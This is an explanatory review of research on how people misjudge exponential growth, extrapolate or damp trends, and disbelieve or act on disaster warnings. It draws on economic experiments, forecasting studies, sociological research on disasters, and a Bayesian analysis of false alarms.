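Exponential growth bias would do less harm if people knew they misjudged compound growth, because they could then ask for help. Levy and Tasoff's 2017 paper tested this with students at the Claremont Colleges in California. A group of 48 answered 32 growth problems without tools. Each student could earn up to $25 on one randomly chosen problem, but earned nothing if the answer was more than 50% off.

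Beforehand, the students bid for the right answer to each problem. They bought it at a randomly drawn price only if that price was below their bid, so they did best by bidding exactly what the answer was worth to them. On their own they earned $11.33 on average, so the right answer was worth about $13.67. The average bid was $5.70, as if they expected to earn more than $19 without help. By this measure, 86% of them were overconfident.

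The most biased students were also the most overconfident. This is partly an artifact of the measure, because a student who earned nothing could not have expected to earn less. Levy and Tasoff conclude that the people who most need financial advice will want it least. But Stango and Zinman found that more-biased households use financial advice more and benefit more from it. The students' overconfidence may therefore not carry over to real financial decisions.

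Cordes and colleagues asked 76 business students at a German university 14 household finance questions, first without a calculator and then with one. Without it, the students were on average 37% confident that an answer was within 10% of the correct one, but only 8% of answers were. They also bid for the calculator on each question. In the table, answers within 10% count as right.

| Type of question | Right without calculator | Right with calculator | What the calculator was worth | Average bid |
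|---|---|---|---|---|
| One growing amount | 11% | 89% | €8.23 | €8.27 |
| Sum or difference of two | 5% | 87% | €8.00 | €8.62 |
| Two combined by multiplying, such as growth and fees | 8% | 78% | €7.49 | €8.78 |
| Regular payments, each growing for a different time | 2% | 10% | €1.62 | €8.65 |

The bids hardly changed with the type of question, although the calculator was almost useless for the last type because few students knew what to calculate. Bids rose by only eight cents for every extra euro the calculator was worth, and depended much more on how unsure a student felt. The Claremont students made a similar mistake when they bid about $4.50 for a spreadsheet that did not measurably improve their earnings.

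Overconfidence therefore does not stop people from paying for help. In both experiments they overestimated what a tool would do for them.

### Education and expertise

General education seems to make little difference to the bias. In Levy and Tasoff's national sample, the bias was unrelated to education or age. Banerjee and colleagues found that people with a university degree were more biased than people without one. McKenzie and Liersch asked the students in the Alan and Bill experiment to explain compound interest, and the 37 who could gave about the same judgments as the other students of how easily Bill could catch up.

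Specific training helps when people have a tool and recognize the problem. The German business students, who had studied compound interest in their first year, got nearly nine in ten of the simplest questions right with a calculator. Without one, their median answer to questions about future values was 54% too low.

McGowan and colleagues tested both experts and 77 laypeople who had volunteered for an Irish television programme on personal finance. The laypeople estimated how much someone would have after paying in €1,000 a year for 40 years at 5% interest. The correct answer is €126,840, but their median answer was about a third of that, roughly €43,000. The payments alone total €40,000, so the median answer included almost no interest.

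The experts were 39 people at a national economics and psychology conference, nearly all of them academic researchers. They answered similar questions about a 30-year period, with 30 seconds for each and no calculator. Their median answer was 4% too high for a single deposit of €1,000 and 8% too high for yearly deposits.

But their individual answers varied widely. The correct answer for the single deposit was €4,322. A quarter of the experts gave 58% of that or less, and 58% is what simple interest would produce. Another quarter gave almost four times the correct amount or more. Most of these experts probably knew to allow for compounding, but they could not judge how much it would add. If AI researchers are like them, their quick guesses about a compounding trend will err widely in both directions, and the median of many guesses will be more reliable than any one expert's guess.

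## When people extrapolate trends too far

People also make the opposite error and expect a recent trend to continue longer, or more strongly, than it does. Economists have studied this most closely in the stock market, where investors tend to expect the highest returns just after shares have done well.

### Investors after a boom

Extrapolative expectations are forecasts that project recent changes forward, often more strongly than the data justify. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) looks for them in six surveys of what Americans expected from the stock market between 1963 and 2011. The respondents, who ranged from private investors to the chief financial officers of large companies, generally expected higher returns when the market had risen over the previous year and when share prices were high relative to dividends. In Gallup's poll of investors,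 the past year's return accounted for 61% of the variation in expectations.

Greenwood and Shleifer estimated from Gallup's survey answers that investors expected a return of 14.3% in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, and 3.9% in February 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis. Shares fell heavily after January 2000 and recovered after February 2009.

Economists' estimates of expected returns moved in the opposite direction from investors' expectations. These estimates use measures such as dividends relative to share prices, because low returns have tended to follow high prices. When investors expected high returns, later returns were low on average, but for four of the six surveys this link was too weak to rule out chance. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence that optimism failed to predict good returns than that it predicted bad ones.

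Some economists distrust such surveys because the answers may depend on wording or respondents may not mean what they say. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that people also acted on their answers, putting more money into stock funds when they said they expected high returns. Some respondents were also chief financial officers, who very likely know what a stock market return is.

A return is a percentage gain, so these investors were extrapolating a growth rate. They could do that and still have exponential growth bias. Suppose shares will return 8% a year, but an investor expects 14% and forgets to compound. The investor expects $1,000 to become $1,700 after five years, which is more than the correct $1,469. But the investor expects only $5,200 after 30 years, about half the correct $10,063.

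### Exaggerating the news

The simplest formula for extrapolation starts from the latest value, *x*ₜ, and adds some multiple *φ* of the latest change:

forecast = *x*ₜ + *φ*(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁)

If *φ* is 1, the formula becomes the linear rule of adding the last gain again. The formula does not depend on what is growing, so someone who uses it treats a share price and a population the same way, even though last year's growth predicts next year's much better for a population.

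Diagnostic expectations are a newer model, in which people start from the correct forecast and exaggerate the news:

forecast = *E*ₜ + *θ*(*E*ₜ − *E*ₜ₋₁)

*E*ₜ is the best possible forecast given what is known now, *E*ₜ₋₁ is the best forecast of the same quantity one period earlier, and *θ* is the degree of exaggeration. If news justifies raising a growth forecast from 2% to 3%, someone with a *θ* of 0.5 raises it to 3.5%. If there is no news, that person's forecast matches the best possible one. The model draws on the idea of representativeness, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A good quarter makes a boom more likely, so people overestimate the chance of one, even if it remains improbable.

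Outside a laboratory nobody knows *E*ₜ, so economists use a test devised by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko. They check whether a forecaster's revisions predict the forecaster's later errors:

outcome − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

If forecasters know how the quantity behaves and use all the available information, their revisions don't predict their errors, so *b* is zero. If they overreact, outcomes fall below the forecasts they have just raised, and *b* is negative. When *b* is −0.3, raising a forecast by one percentage point goes with an outcome 0.3 points lower relative to the new forecast.

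*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the test to 22 series of professional forecasts of US output, inflation, interest rates and similar quantities. Individual forecasters usually overreacted, with an average *θ* of about 0.5, but the average forecast across forecasters usually underreacted.

Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average underreacts, because they have different information. For example, ten analysts might each hold a different clue that the economy is picking up. Together the clues would justify raising the growth forecast by 2 points, but each one alone justifies only 0.8. If every analyst exaggerates by half, each raises the forecast by 1.2 points. All of them have overreacted to their own clue, but their average is still 0.8 points below what the combined clues would support. The median of many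 experts' guesses may therefore be slow to follow when a trend changes.

But careless answers also make *b* negative, even when nobody overreacts. If a forecaster accidentally types a number one point too high, the revision is one point too high and the error one point too low. Individual forecasters also underreacted to news about short-term interest rates, so not every series showed overreaction.

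### How long a change lasts

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, avoided these problems by inventing the process themselves. Each new value was

next value = *ρ* × current value + random shock

The long-run average was zero, and the persistence, *ρ*, was the share of a deviation from that average that carries over to the next period. Each value is independent of the previous one when *ρ* is 0, while a *ρ* of 1 means the quantity stays where it is until another shock moves it.

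In the experiment, 207 people recruited online each saw 40 past values of a series with one of six levels of persistence, then made forecasts for 40 rounds. More accurate forecasts earned higher pay. The table shows forecasts after a reading of 20, about the size of a typical shock, calculated from the persistence estimates in the paper's 2021 version.

| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Best forecast after a reading of 20 | Participants' forecast |
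|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 12 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 16 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 20 | 20 |

People overreacted most to the latest value when it was least useful for predicting the next one, and hardly at all when it was the best guide available. They also overreacted more when they forecast further ahead. A model in which people extrapolate by a fixed rule exaggerates the first pattern, because it assumes they carry forward almost as much of a temporary change as of a lasting one. The diagnostic expectations model understates it. When persistence is zero, the latest value contains no information about the next one, so the model predicts no overreaction, but participants carried 45% of the latest value forward.

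Afrouzi and colleagues think people rely too heavily on the latest number when judging the long-run average, because it is on their minds. In a follow-up experiment, they drew a red line at zero for some participants and made others click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. Both groups overreacted less. Telling MIT engineering and computer science students the type of process, but not its parameters, made no difference.

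Fuller information doesn't remove the error. In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) gave students in Osaka the exact formula, including the value of *ρ*, and checked that they understood it. In one group *ρ* was 0 and the best forecast was always 75. When these students raised their forecast for the current period by one point, they raised the next period's by about 0.64 points. Of the 30 students analysed, 29 behaved as if the process had some persistence.

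Duffy and colleagues conclude that overestimating persistence explains their results better than diagnostic expectations do. When they gave each student a different noisy clue about the current value, individual students overreacted but the median forecast underreacted. The professional forecasters showed the same pattern.

### Expecting trends to fade

Trend damping is forecasting that a trend will continue more weakly than it has so far. *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (Lawrence and Makridakis, 1989) compared 350 MBA students' forecasts for 18 series, with different trends and amounts of randomness, to those from a simple regression. The students' forecasts tended to lie below upward trends and above downward ones. Their confidence intervals also took too little account of how random each series was.

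Psychologists usually explained damping by anchoring, meaning that people start from the last value and adjust too little for the trend. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) compared this with two other explanations. People might pull every forecast towards the average of the trends they have seen in the same experiment, or they might have learned from everyday experience that trends usually fade.

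In the first of three experiments by Harvey and Reimers, 662 people extended curves that were speeding up, straight or levelling off. As expected, they forecast too little growth for most of the steeper curves, but they forecast too much for the curves that were levelling off most sharply. Harvey and Reimers call this overestimate anti-damping. Anchoring can't explain it, because someone who adjusts too little from the last value would never overshoot.

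The second experiment used only straight lines and paid participants for accuracy. People underestimated the steep lines and overestimated the shallow ones. These errors can cancel out, which may explain why people in the scatterplot study extended straight lines with so little bias. Forecasts for the same line were also higher when the other lines in the session were steeper.

In the third experiment, each person saw only one series, so no earlier series could influence the forecast. Forecasts from the 965 participants again showed damping for straight and accelerating trends and some anti-damping for trends that were levelling off. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people already have an idea of how growth normally goes and adjust each forecast towards it.

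That idea may serve people well outside the laboratory, because populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies all tend to grow quickly and then level off. Gardner and McKenzie's *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985) supports this with a test on 1,001 real time series. A statistical method that damped erratic trends was more accurate than methods that extended them in a straight line, particularly for forecasts far ahead. Harvey and Reimers report that a later forecasting competition with 3,003 series produced the same result.

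The case for adaptation still rests partly on ruling out other explanations, because Harvey and Reimers did not measure what trends their participants had met in daily life. The best direct support is Keren's finding that Israelis who had lived through high inflation gave higher price forecasts than Canadians. A habit that improves forecasts on average can still produce a very inaccurate forecast for one series. In the damping experiments the trends continued, so damping them made people's forecasts less accurate.

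Fansher, Adkins and colleagues suggest in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (2022) that people may underestimate exponential growth because they expect it to slow. They note that the United States had 75 reported cases on 1 March 2020 and 7,038 on 18 March. Cases were doubling every 2.6 days, and at that rate would have reached about 1.9 million by 8 April. The actual count was roughly 400,000. Expecting a marked slowdown would have been right, but assuming the same number of new cases each day would still have produced a forecast that was far too low.

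### Growth with large ups and downs

People can overestimate a volatile, growing quantity without extrapolating any trend. *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) described an imaginary asset to students in Berlin. The asset starts at 100 and in each of 12 periods either gains 70% or loses 60%, with equal chances.

Suppose an asset starts at 100 and has an equal chance of gaining 70% or losing 60% in each of 12 rounds. The average change is a gain of 5% per round, so the average outcome is 100 × 1.05¹², or about 180. But a gain and a loss together multiply the value by 1.7 × 0.4, or 0.68. The most likely result is six gains and six losses, which leaves the asset at 100 × 0.68⁶, or about 9.9. That is also the median, so at least half of all paths end there or lower. The average is high only because of a few very lucky paths, such as the one in 4,096 that gains every time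 and ends above 58,000.

The students had to guess the most likely final price and could win €20 for a good guess. For this asset, 87% guessed too high, and half of them guessed above 120, more than 12 times the correct answer. The table shows all four assets in the experiment.

| Equally likely changes | Average outcome | Typical outcome | Result of adding percentages | Students' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
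| +70% or −60% | 180 | 9.9 | 160 | 87% too high |
| +40% or −30% | 180 | 89 | 160 | 70% too high |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 180 | 179 | 160 | 57% too low |
| +80% or +10% | 8,638 | 6,025 | 640 | 89% too low |

Ensthaler and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to adding percentage changes instead of multiplying them. Adding gives 160 for each of the first three assets, which is far too high when losses are large and only slightly too low when growth is slow and steady. For the last asset, adding gives barely a tenth of the correct answer. The students' guesses varied widely, so most students probably did not do exactly this sum, but the model correctly predicts the direction of the error in every row.

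One group of students judged both the second and the fourth asset. Since 70% of them guessed too high on one and 89% guessed too low on the other, more than half must have made both errors within a few minutes. These students did not generally tend to forecast high or low.

Experience helped only a little. In a separate experiment, 68 students bet on the first asset five times and saw a sample result after each round. In the fifth round, 86% still overestimated its typical outcome. The bias shrank considerably when the researchers worked through the asset's possible two-period results and pointed out how lopsided they were.

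### One forecast, two possible futures

Suppose a quantity rose from 1 to 2 last year, and a forecaster who assumes linear growth predicts it will reach 7 after five more years. If the quantity keeps doubling every year, it will reach 64, and the forecast will be too low by a factor of about nine. If growth slows to 50% next year and the growth rate halves every year after that, the quantity will reach only about 4.6, and the same forecast will be about 50% too high.

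A forecaster who extends the doubling is exactly right in the first case and 14 times too high in the second. Knowing how to compound doesn't help the forecaster tell which case applies, because that depends on whether the growth rate will last. For the same reason, someone who extrapolates an AI measure from its latest doubling time may still be biased.

The experiments' results are consistent with each other if people adjust their forecasts too little from one process to another. In Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment, true persistence ranged from 0 to 1, but the forecasts implied a range of only 0.45 to 0.99. In the pollution problem, typical answers implied a yearly multiplier of about 1.22 instead of the correct 2.72. People carried forward too much of a change that would vanish, about the right amount of one that would last, and far too little of one that would multiply. This comparison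 is only suggestive, because one experiment used random fluctuations around an average and the other used a smooth climb.

Forecasts are most likely to be too low when growth is steep, stays at a constant percentage rate and has many periods left to run. An early epidemic that nobody is containing meets all three conditions, and a savings account with a fixed interest rate meets the last two. People who expect growth to fade are wrong in these cases because nothing has begun to slow it yet.

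People are more likely to overestimate when the latest change is mostly chance, as with a year of good stock returns, or when growth is already levelling off. They are also more likely to overestimate the typical outcome when there are large losses along the way. Hope may also raise forecasts. In the single-series experiment by Harvey and Reimers, people gave higher forecasts when a graph showed a company's profits than when it showed its losses, though they may also have expected managers to reduce the losses.

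People also have to forecast the growth rate itself, and estimates of it can be noisy. If recent data suggest that an AI measure's doubling time has shortened, part of the change may be chance, and the experiments on persistence suggest that people will project too much of it into the future. They may then also underestimate how much growth compounds at the new rate. Which error is larger would depend on how far ahead they look, as it did for the investor who expected 14%.

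Both errors get worse as people forecast further ahead. The gap between linear and exponential growth widens every year, and Afrouzi and colleagues found more overreaction at longer horizons. Harvey and Reimers found that noisier data increased both the damping of steep curves and the anti-damping of flattening ones. A long horizon and poor data are therefore reasons to expect a larger error, but they don't indicate whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

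## Why people disbelieve warnings of disasters

People warned of a flood or fire by a siren, a neighbour or the radio usually doubt the warning at first. Sociologists have found this for decades in interviews after such disasters.

On 16 June 1965, a flood struck Denver, Colorado, and about 3,700 families left their homes. *Families in Disaster* (Drabek and Boggs, 1968) reports on interviews with a random sample of 278 of these families. They first reacted to the warnings with marked disbelief, whatever the source. *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1973) reports that 52% got their first warning from radio or television. Every family in the sample had left home, so disbelief was only their first reaction. Because the sample excluded families who stayed, it can't show how many people never believed the warning.

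*Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988) draws on hundreds of field studies, most of them American, to show that people first explain a strange sign as something ordinary. They take an explosion for a truck backfiring and an earthquake for heavy traffic. If a warning is vague, they read it as optimistically as they can. *Human Response to Disasters* (Mikami and Ikeda, 1985) confirms that people tend to interpret signs of danger this way, and suggests that repeated, consistent information would help.

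### How disbelief became a bias

The sociologist Thomas Drabek collected the findings of this research in *Human System Responses to Disaster* (1986) and wrote that the initial response to a disaster warning is disbelief. Calling this disbelief a bias implies that people should have believed the warning, given what they knew at the time. Interviews about how they reacted can't establish that.

Normalcy bias is usually defined as underestimating the probability of a disaster or the disruption it will cause. This definition comes from a 1994 article by Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health service who had helped coordinate the teams that dealt with victims of the Gulf War. They argue that disaster managers should preserve as much continuity as possible in people's lives, and that two misconceptions get in the way. One is normalcy bias, and the other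 is "abnormalcy bias", which is underestimating how well victims can cope. Omer and Alon used the two biases to explain bad decisions and did not measure how common they are.

Officials can be biased about both the likelihood of a disaster and the public's ability to use a warning. The reference page *Normalcy Bias* paraphrases an example from Omer and Alon in which authorities keep quiet about a danger because they think it is unlikely and think the public could not use the information.

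Quarantelli had mentioned the term six years before Omer and Alon, as one already in use. In Japan, researchers such as Osamu Hiroi of the University of Tokyo began using a translation of it around 1990, according to Osanai (2014), in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* ("Normalcy bias and the effectiveness of disaster information"). Osanai describes the bias as a defence against stress, in which people convince themselves that something unpleasant isn't real. One example is a person who blames the laundry when last season's clothes feel tight. Osanai's description includes a claim about motive that neither Drabek's finding nor Omer and Alon's definition requires.

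### Where the 80% figure comes from

Popular accounts often say that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. An older version of Wikipedia's *Normalcy bias* gives no percentage. The current version gives 80% and cites Gizmodo's 2013 article *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, which says "about 70%". The Gizmodo article names no study for this number and doesn't link it to any of the four publications credited at the end. One of the four is the journal that published Omer and Alon's article, and another had published a study of deaths in the 1991 Bangladesh cyclone.

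Gizmodo adds that 10–15% of people act appropriately and another 10–15% "freak out". This closely resembles a three-way split that popular writers attribute to John Leach, a psychologist who studies survival. Outdoor Life's *Your Brain on Survival* (2016) calls it the "10/80/10 rule": in an emergency, 10% of people act rationally, 80% are stunned and 10% become hysterical. Neatorama's *How to Survive a Disaster* (2015) says Leach found that around 75% of people were bewildered. A blog post, *the first people* (2011), quotes an account in which 10–15% panic, 10–20% stay cool and the rest are dazed, which leaves 65–80%. Leach's split is therefore the most likely origin of the figure, although Gizmodo doesn't mention him.

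The idea of a dazed majority is older than Leach's work. The same blog post describes how Lionel Wigram, a British officer, noticed in 1943 that when a platoon came under fire, a few soldiers broke down, a few reacted bravely and most were bewildered. The psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst later estimated that most disaster victims are stunned. Tyhurst's *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951) divides their behaviour into three phases, the first of which begins when the disaster strikes, after the time for warnings has passed.

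These figures count people who were dazed during an emergency, so they don't measure how many disbelieved a warning beforehand. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* mixes the two when it says that 70–80% of people are stunned in a disaster and then recommends drills to prevent delays from normalcy bias. No study in this chain supports the claim that 80% of people have the bias.

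### Disbelief, denial, freezing and lack of means

Gizmodo's main example of normalcy bias is the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, after which uninjured passengers stayed in their seats and watched the flames approach. But these passengers could see the fire, so they did not need to believe a warning to know about it. In *Survival psychology*, Leach (2011) explains such cases as freezing, in which a threat impairs the mental abilities people need to act.

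Leach's evidence includes a test of parachutists' working memory shortly before a jump, after landing and on a day without jumping. Their capacity was lower before the jump, and experienced parachutists did no better than novices. Leach suggests this may explain why some parachutists never open their reserve when the main canopy fails. Such cases account for 11% of parachuting deaths. In another of Leach's examples, a hostage on an airliner remembered thinking "How extraordinary – that man has a gun" but being too stunned to respond.

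Quarantelli, by contrast, reports that people in danger are very rarely passive, and Auf der Heide, in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, treats the idea that victims are stunned and helpless as a myth. Part of their disagreement with Leach may come from the events they studied. Leach writes mostly about crashes, fires and sinking ships, where people may have only seconds or minutes. Quarantelli writes mainly about disasters that strike whole communities, and does not expect people to behave the same way in a nightclub fire or a transport accident.

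Osanai describes denial as rejecting evidence because it is distressing. People can also disbelieve a warning for other reasons, as when a resident doubts a siren because it gave a false alarm last month. To show denial, a researcher would need evidence that people doubt bad news more than equally well-supported good news.

Other people believe the warning but have no way to act on it. The magazine Nautilus describes a resident named Becker who heard a flood siren and found the traffic out of town at a standstill. She went home and waited in her driveway, expecting to die. A crew working on the warning system had set off the siren by accident, and it sounded for more than 40 minutes. A researcher who recorded only that Becker stayed might have attributed this to normalcy bias, although she had believed a false alarm.

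People may also lack information. In July 1982, up to 187 millimetres of rain fell on the Nagasaki area of Japan in an hour, and the flood left 299 people dead or missing. *Influence Factor on Refuge of People in the Nagasaki Flood Disaster* (Imamoto, Ishigaki and Ohtoshi) reports a survey of residents, which found that the main influences on whether they took refuge were the information they received and their awareness of disaster prevention. Better information would help people who didn't know they should leave, but not people who had frozen.

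### How small disasters set the imagined maximum

A short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Normalcy bias*, suggests that societies used to small hazards treat them as the upper limit of what can happen. It gives the example of a flood plain, where people build once defences stop the regular minor floods, although the defences won't stop an occasional major one.

The worst flood in memory is a poor upper limit on future floods. Suppose a resident has lived beside a river for 30 years, and the size of each year's worst flood is independent of the others, with no long-term trend. Next year's worst flood has only a 1 in 31 chance of setting a new record, so the resident will probably be right to expect nothing worse that year. But the largest flood in any 60-year period is equally likely to fall in either half, so there is a 50% chance that the next 30 years will bring a flood larger than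 any the resident has seen.

Personal memory is even less useful for judging rare events. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 74% chance of not occurring in 30 years. If engineers build a wall that stops every flood below a certain height, residents may go decades without seeing any flood, while the chance of one high enough to top the wall stays the same.

Experience can also make people more careful. Quarantelli notes that places with frequent floods or hurricanes may develop a "disaster subculture", in which residents learn to prepare. In some of these places, residents accept official warnings without checking them. What people learn probably depends on whether past events did enough damage to show them what a worse one could do.

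Survivors' accounts of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan describe people who felt extraordinary shaking but didn't worry about a tsunami, and others who made light of the tsunami warning. These accounts don't show how common such reactions were. Miyamura and Tanaka (2016), in *Analysis of Change of Disaster Prevention Awareness in Hidaka City, Hokkaido*, compared a survey taken right after that earthquake with one from 2014 and attributed residents' attitudes partly to normalcy bias. Toyama and Nagamine (2022), in *Is there a normality bias in the spread of COVID-19?*, surveyed 710 adults in Tokyo and concluded that the bias can also occur in a slow disaster. Surveys like these can show that people are less worried than experts would like, but calling that a bias also requires knowing how worried they should be.

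### When doubt is reasonable

Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, mention an argument that people who underreact to fire alarms may have good reasons, since fires are unlikely and most alarms are false or tests. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, supports this argument by showing that a fire can still be unlikely after an alarm sounds.

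Suppose each heavy storm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a dam. A siren sounds in 90% of the storms that break it, and falsely in 5% of the storms that don't. The chance that the dam has broken, given that the siren is sounding, is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8%. In 100,000 storms, the dam would break 100 times and the siren would catch 90 of those breaks. It would also sound in 4,995 of the other 99,900 storms. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms would be real, because storms that leave the dam intact are so much more common.

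A resident who hears the siren and thinks "probably a false alarm" is therefore right. Leaving may still be worthwhile, because the siren means the probability of a flood is 1.8% rather than 0.1%. If leaving costs $200 and would prevent a $100,000 loss in a real flood, it avoids about $1,770 of losses on average each time the siren sounds, a net saving of about $1,570. At these odds, leaving makes sense when the avoidable loss is more than about 57 times the cost of leaving. Someone who follows this rule will leave home unnecessarily about 55 times for every real flood, but will still save money on average.

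The answer depends heavily on how often the siren is wrong and how common the danger is. Throughout the table, the siren sounds for 90% of real events.

| False alarms, as a share of storms that do no damage | Chance of disaster after the siren, if 1 storm in 1,000 breaks the dam | The same, if 1 storm in 100 breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% |

Residents can make two mistakes. They may leave their estimate at 0.1%, as if there had been no siren, which fits the definition of normalcy bias. Or they may correctly estimate 1.8% but do nothing just because the warning is probably false. To distinguish these mistakes, an interviewer would have to ask how likely people thought the disaster was and what hardship leaving would have caused them. Some people who stay have made neither mistake. For someone caring for a bedridden parent, for example,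 the harm from leaving may outweigh a 1.8% risk.

Looking for confirmation makes sense too. A second warning that is just as reliable and independent of the first would raise the probability from 1.8% to about 24%, while a neighbour repeating the same siren would leave it at 1.8%.

Osanai reports that over about five years, only 1–2% of people in Japan who were warned of a life-threatening landslide evacuated, and says normalcy bias is one possible explanation among others. If each warning covered thousands of homes and a landslide hit a few of them, nearly everyone who stayed would have been safe. Whether they were right to stay depends on how large the risk was and how hard it was to leave.

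Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias isn't strong when people face an alert and mostly takes shape afterwards, when people try to make sense of what happened. This is plausible because everyone knows after a flood that the warning was true, so a reasonable doubt can look like a refusal to face facts. Researchers also have less reason to interview people who ignored a warning when no flood came. Yamori's argument weakens conclusions that rest on interviews after a disaster, but it doesn't explain away the cases in which people were slow to react to obvious danger.

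### False alarms and the fear of panic

False alarms should make a reasonable person trust a siren less, as the table shows, but it is harder to establish how much they do in practice. In 1955 a false report that a dam had broken spread through Port Jervis, New York, while the town was still cleaning up after a flood. Of the residents interviewed, 45% had already heard rumours of a dam break. People were no more likely to evacuate when the alarm came from an official source. Ten years later, Denver families similarly doubted warnings from any source. But a single false alarm can't show how Port Jervis would have responded to the next one, so researchers would need to compare similar places with different histories of false alarms.

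The content of a warning may matter more than who gives it. Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed research on warnings of nuclear power plant emergencies and found that whether people take protective action depends on what the warning contains and how it reaches them. Mileti and Peek also rejected several popular beliefs about how the public responds.

Officials sometimes hold back warnings because they fear causing mass panic. Quarantelli finds that such panic is very rare in disasters, because it requires several conditions at once: a confined space, immediate danger, a belief that escape is still possible, and a sense of being alone. These conditions are more likely in a theatre fire than in a flooded town. Evacuations are usually orderly, and evacuating drivers have far fewer accidents than normal. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*,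 adds that people under threat typically seek out familiar people and places instead of fleeing, and may delay flight so long that they endanger their lives.

The belief that crowds panic in emergencies persists. When Drury and colleagues surveyed 448 people in Britain, football stewards, students and other members of the public agreed with it, while police officers and civilian safety professionals neither agreed nor disagreed. All five groups agreed that emotion and instinct overcome rational thought in crowds during emergencies.

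This belief affects what the public hears. Drury and colleagues note that some building managers announce a fire in code, such as a call for "Inspector Sands", so that the public won't understand. In December 2004, officials in Thailand who knew of the Indian Ocean earthquake discussed a possible tsunami and decided not to alert the public, reportedly for fear of causing panic. Softening a warning to keep people calm is risky because people who already doubt it will take any vagueness as a reason to stay.

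## How people confirm a warning and decide to act

A resident who hears a flood siren and phones a neighbour before packing may doubt the siren, or may believe it and want to know which road is still open. The delay looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers divide the response to a warning into steps and look for where people stop or slow down.

### From hearing to acting

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and arranged the findings as a sequence. People hear a warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to them ("personalizing"), and then choose a response and carry it out. At any point, they may also look for information that backs up the warning ("confirming"), which affects every other step.

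People may not hear a warning because they are asleep, out of range of the siren, or so used to a television in the background that they don't take it in. Those who hear it may not understand it as the sender intended. One resident imagines a flood as a wall of water and another as ankle-deep runoff, and a 50% chance can sound certain or unlikely. People may also not believe a warning because they think it is mistaken. Emergency managers often worry that false alarms make people disbelieve later warnings, but Mileti and Sorensen concluded that nobody had shown this to be true of warnings in general.

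People can also believe a warning but assume it is for somebody else. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of residents of Boulder, Colorado, after a severe flood. More than a quarter of those who had received a phone alert did not think it applied to them. US phone alerts at the time described the danger zone only as "in this area" and also reached people outside it.

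The last step fails when people have no car, can't find a pet or refuse. Harry Truman, who ran a lodge near Mount St. Helens in Washington State, heard the warnings in 1980 and believed the volcano would erupt, but he refused to leave.

Small losses at each of the five steps from hearing a warning to responding add up. If 10% of the remaining residents dropped out at each step, only 59% would act. Preventing all the losses at one step would raise that to just 66%.

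Real responses are less orderly than this sequence. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who evacuates to skip school and party with friends, and an older woman who leaves only because her daughter insists. Either could leave without believing the warning. Mileti and Sorensen built the sequence from studies that each covered a few steps, and they said the whole model still needed testing.

Staying put can also be a good response to a warning. When Hurricane Hugo struck in 1989, thousands of people evacuated, thousands sheltered at home and thousands did nothing. Mileti and Sorensen judge that most of them chose correctly for where they lived, because the warnings were detailed enough to show people their local risk.

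### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) gives more weight to what people think they can do about a danger. The model begins with warnings, signs of the danger itself, and the behaviour of other people. A tornado's roar is hard to mistake, but people can easily misread the sea drawing back before a tsunami, and radiation gives no sign at all.

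People then have to receive the information, pay attention to it and understand the words. In Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast tornado warnings that never reached residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. People who do hear a warning may not understand technical terms such as "millirem", a unit of radiation dose.

The information that gets through to people shapes their beliefs about the threat, the available protective actions (steps that reduce harm, such as evacuating), and the authorities and other people involved. They then work through five questions with those beliefs in mind.

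| Stage | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the risk | Is the threat real? | People go on seeing the situation as normal despite signs that it isn't |
| Assessing the risk | Do I need to protect myself? | People can't tell whether their home is in the danger zone |
| Searching for an action | What could I do? | Officials say to boil drinking water but not whether that includes water for ice or brushing teeth |
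| Assessing the actions | Which option is best? | The plan has no destination, route or means of transport |
| Acting | Do I have to do it now? | People wait until bad weather and traffic have slowed the roads |

People who can't answer one of these questions with a clear yes or no look for more information if they think there is time. They decide what they need to know, where to get it and whether they need it now. They then start the process again with whatever they find, and Lindell and Perry caution that an ambiguous warning can keep people repeating it until it is too late to act. When a warning comes from a highly trusted source, people sometimes skip the whole process and leave at once.

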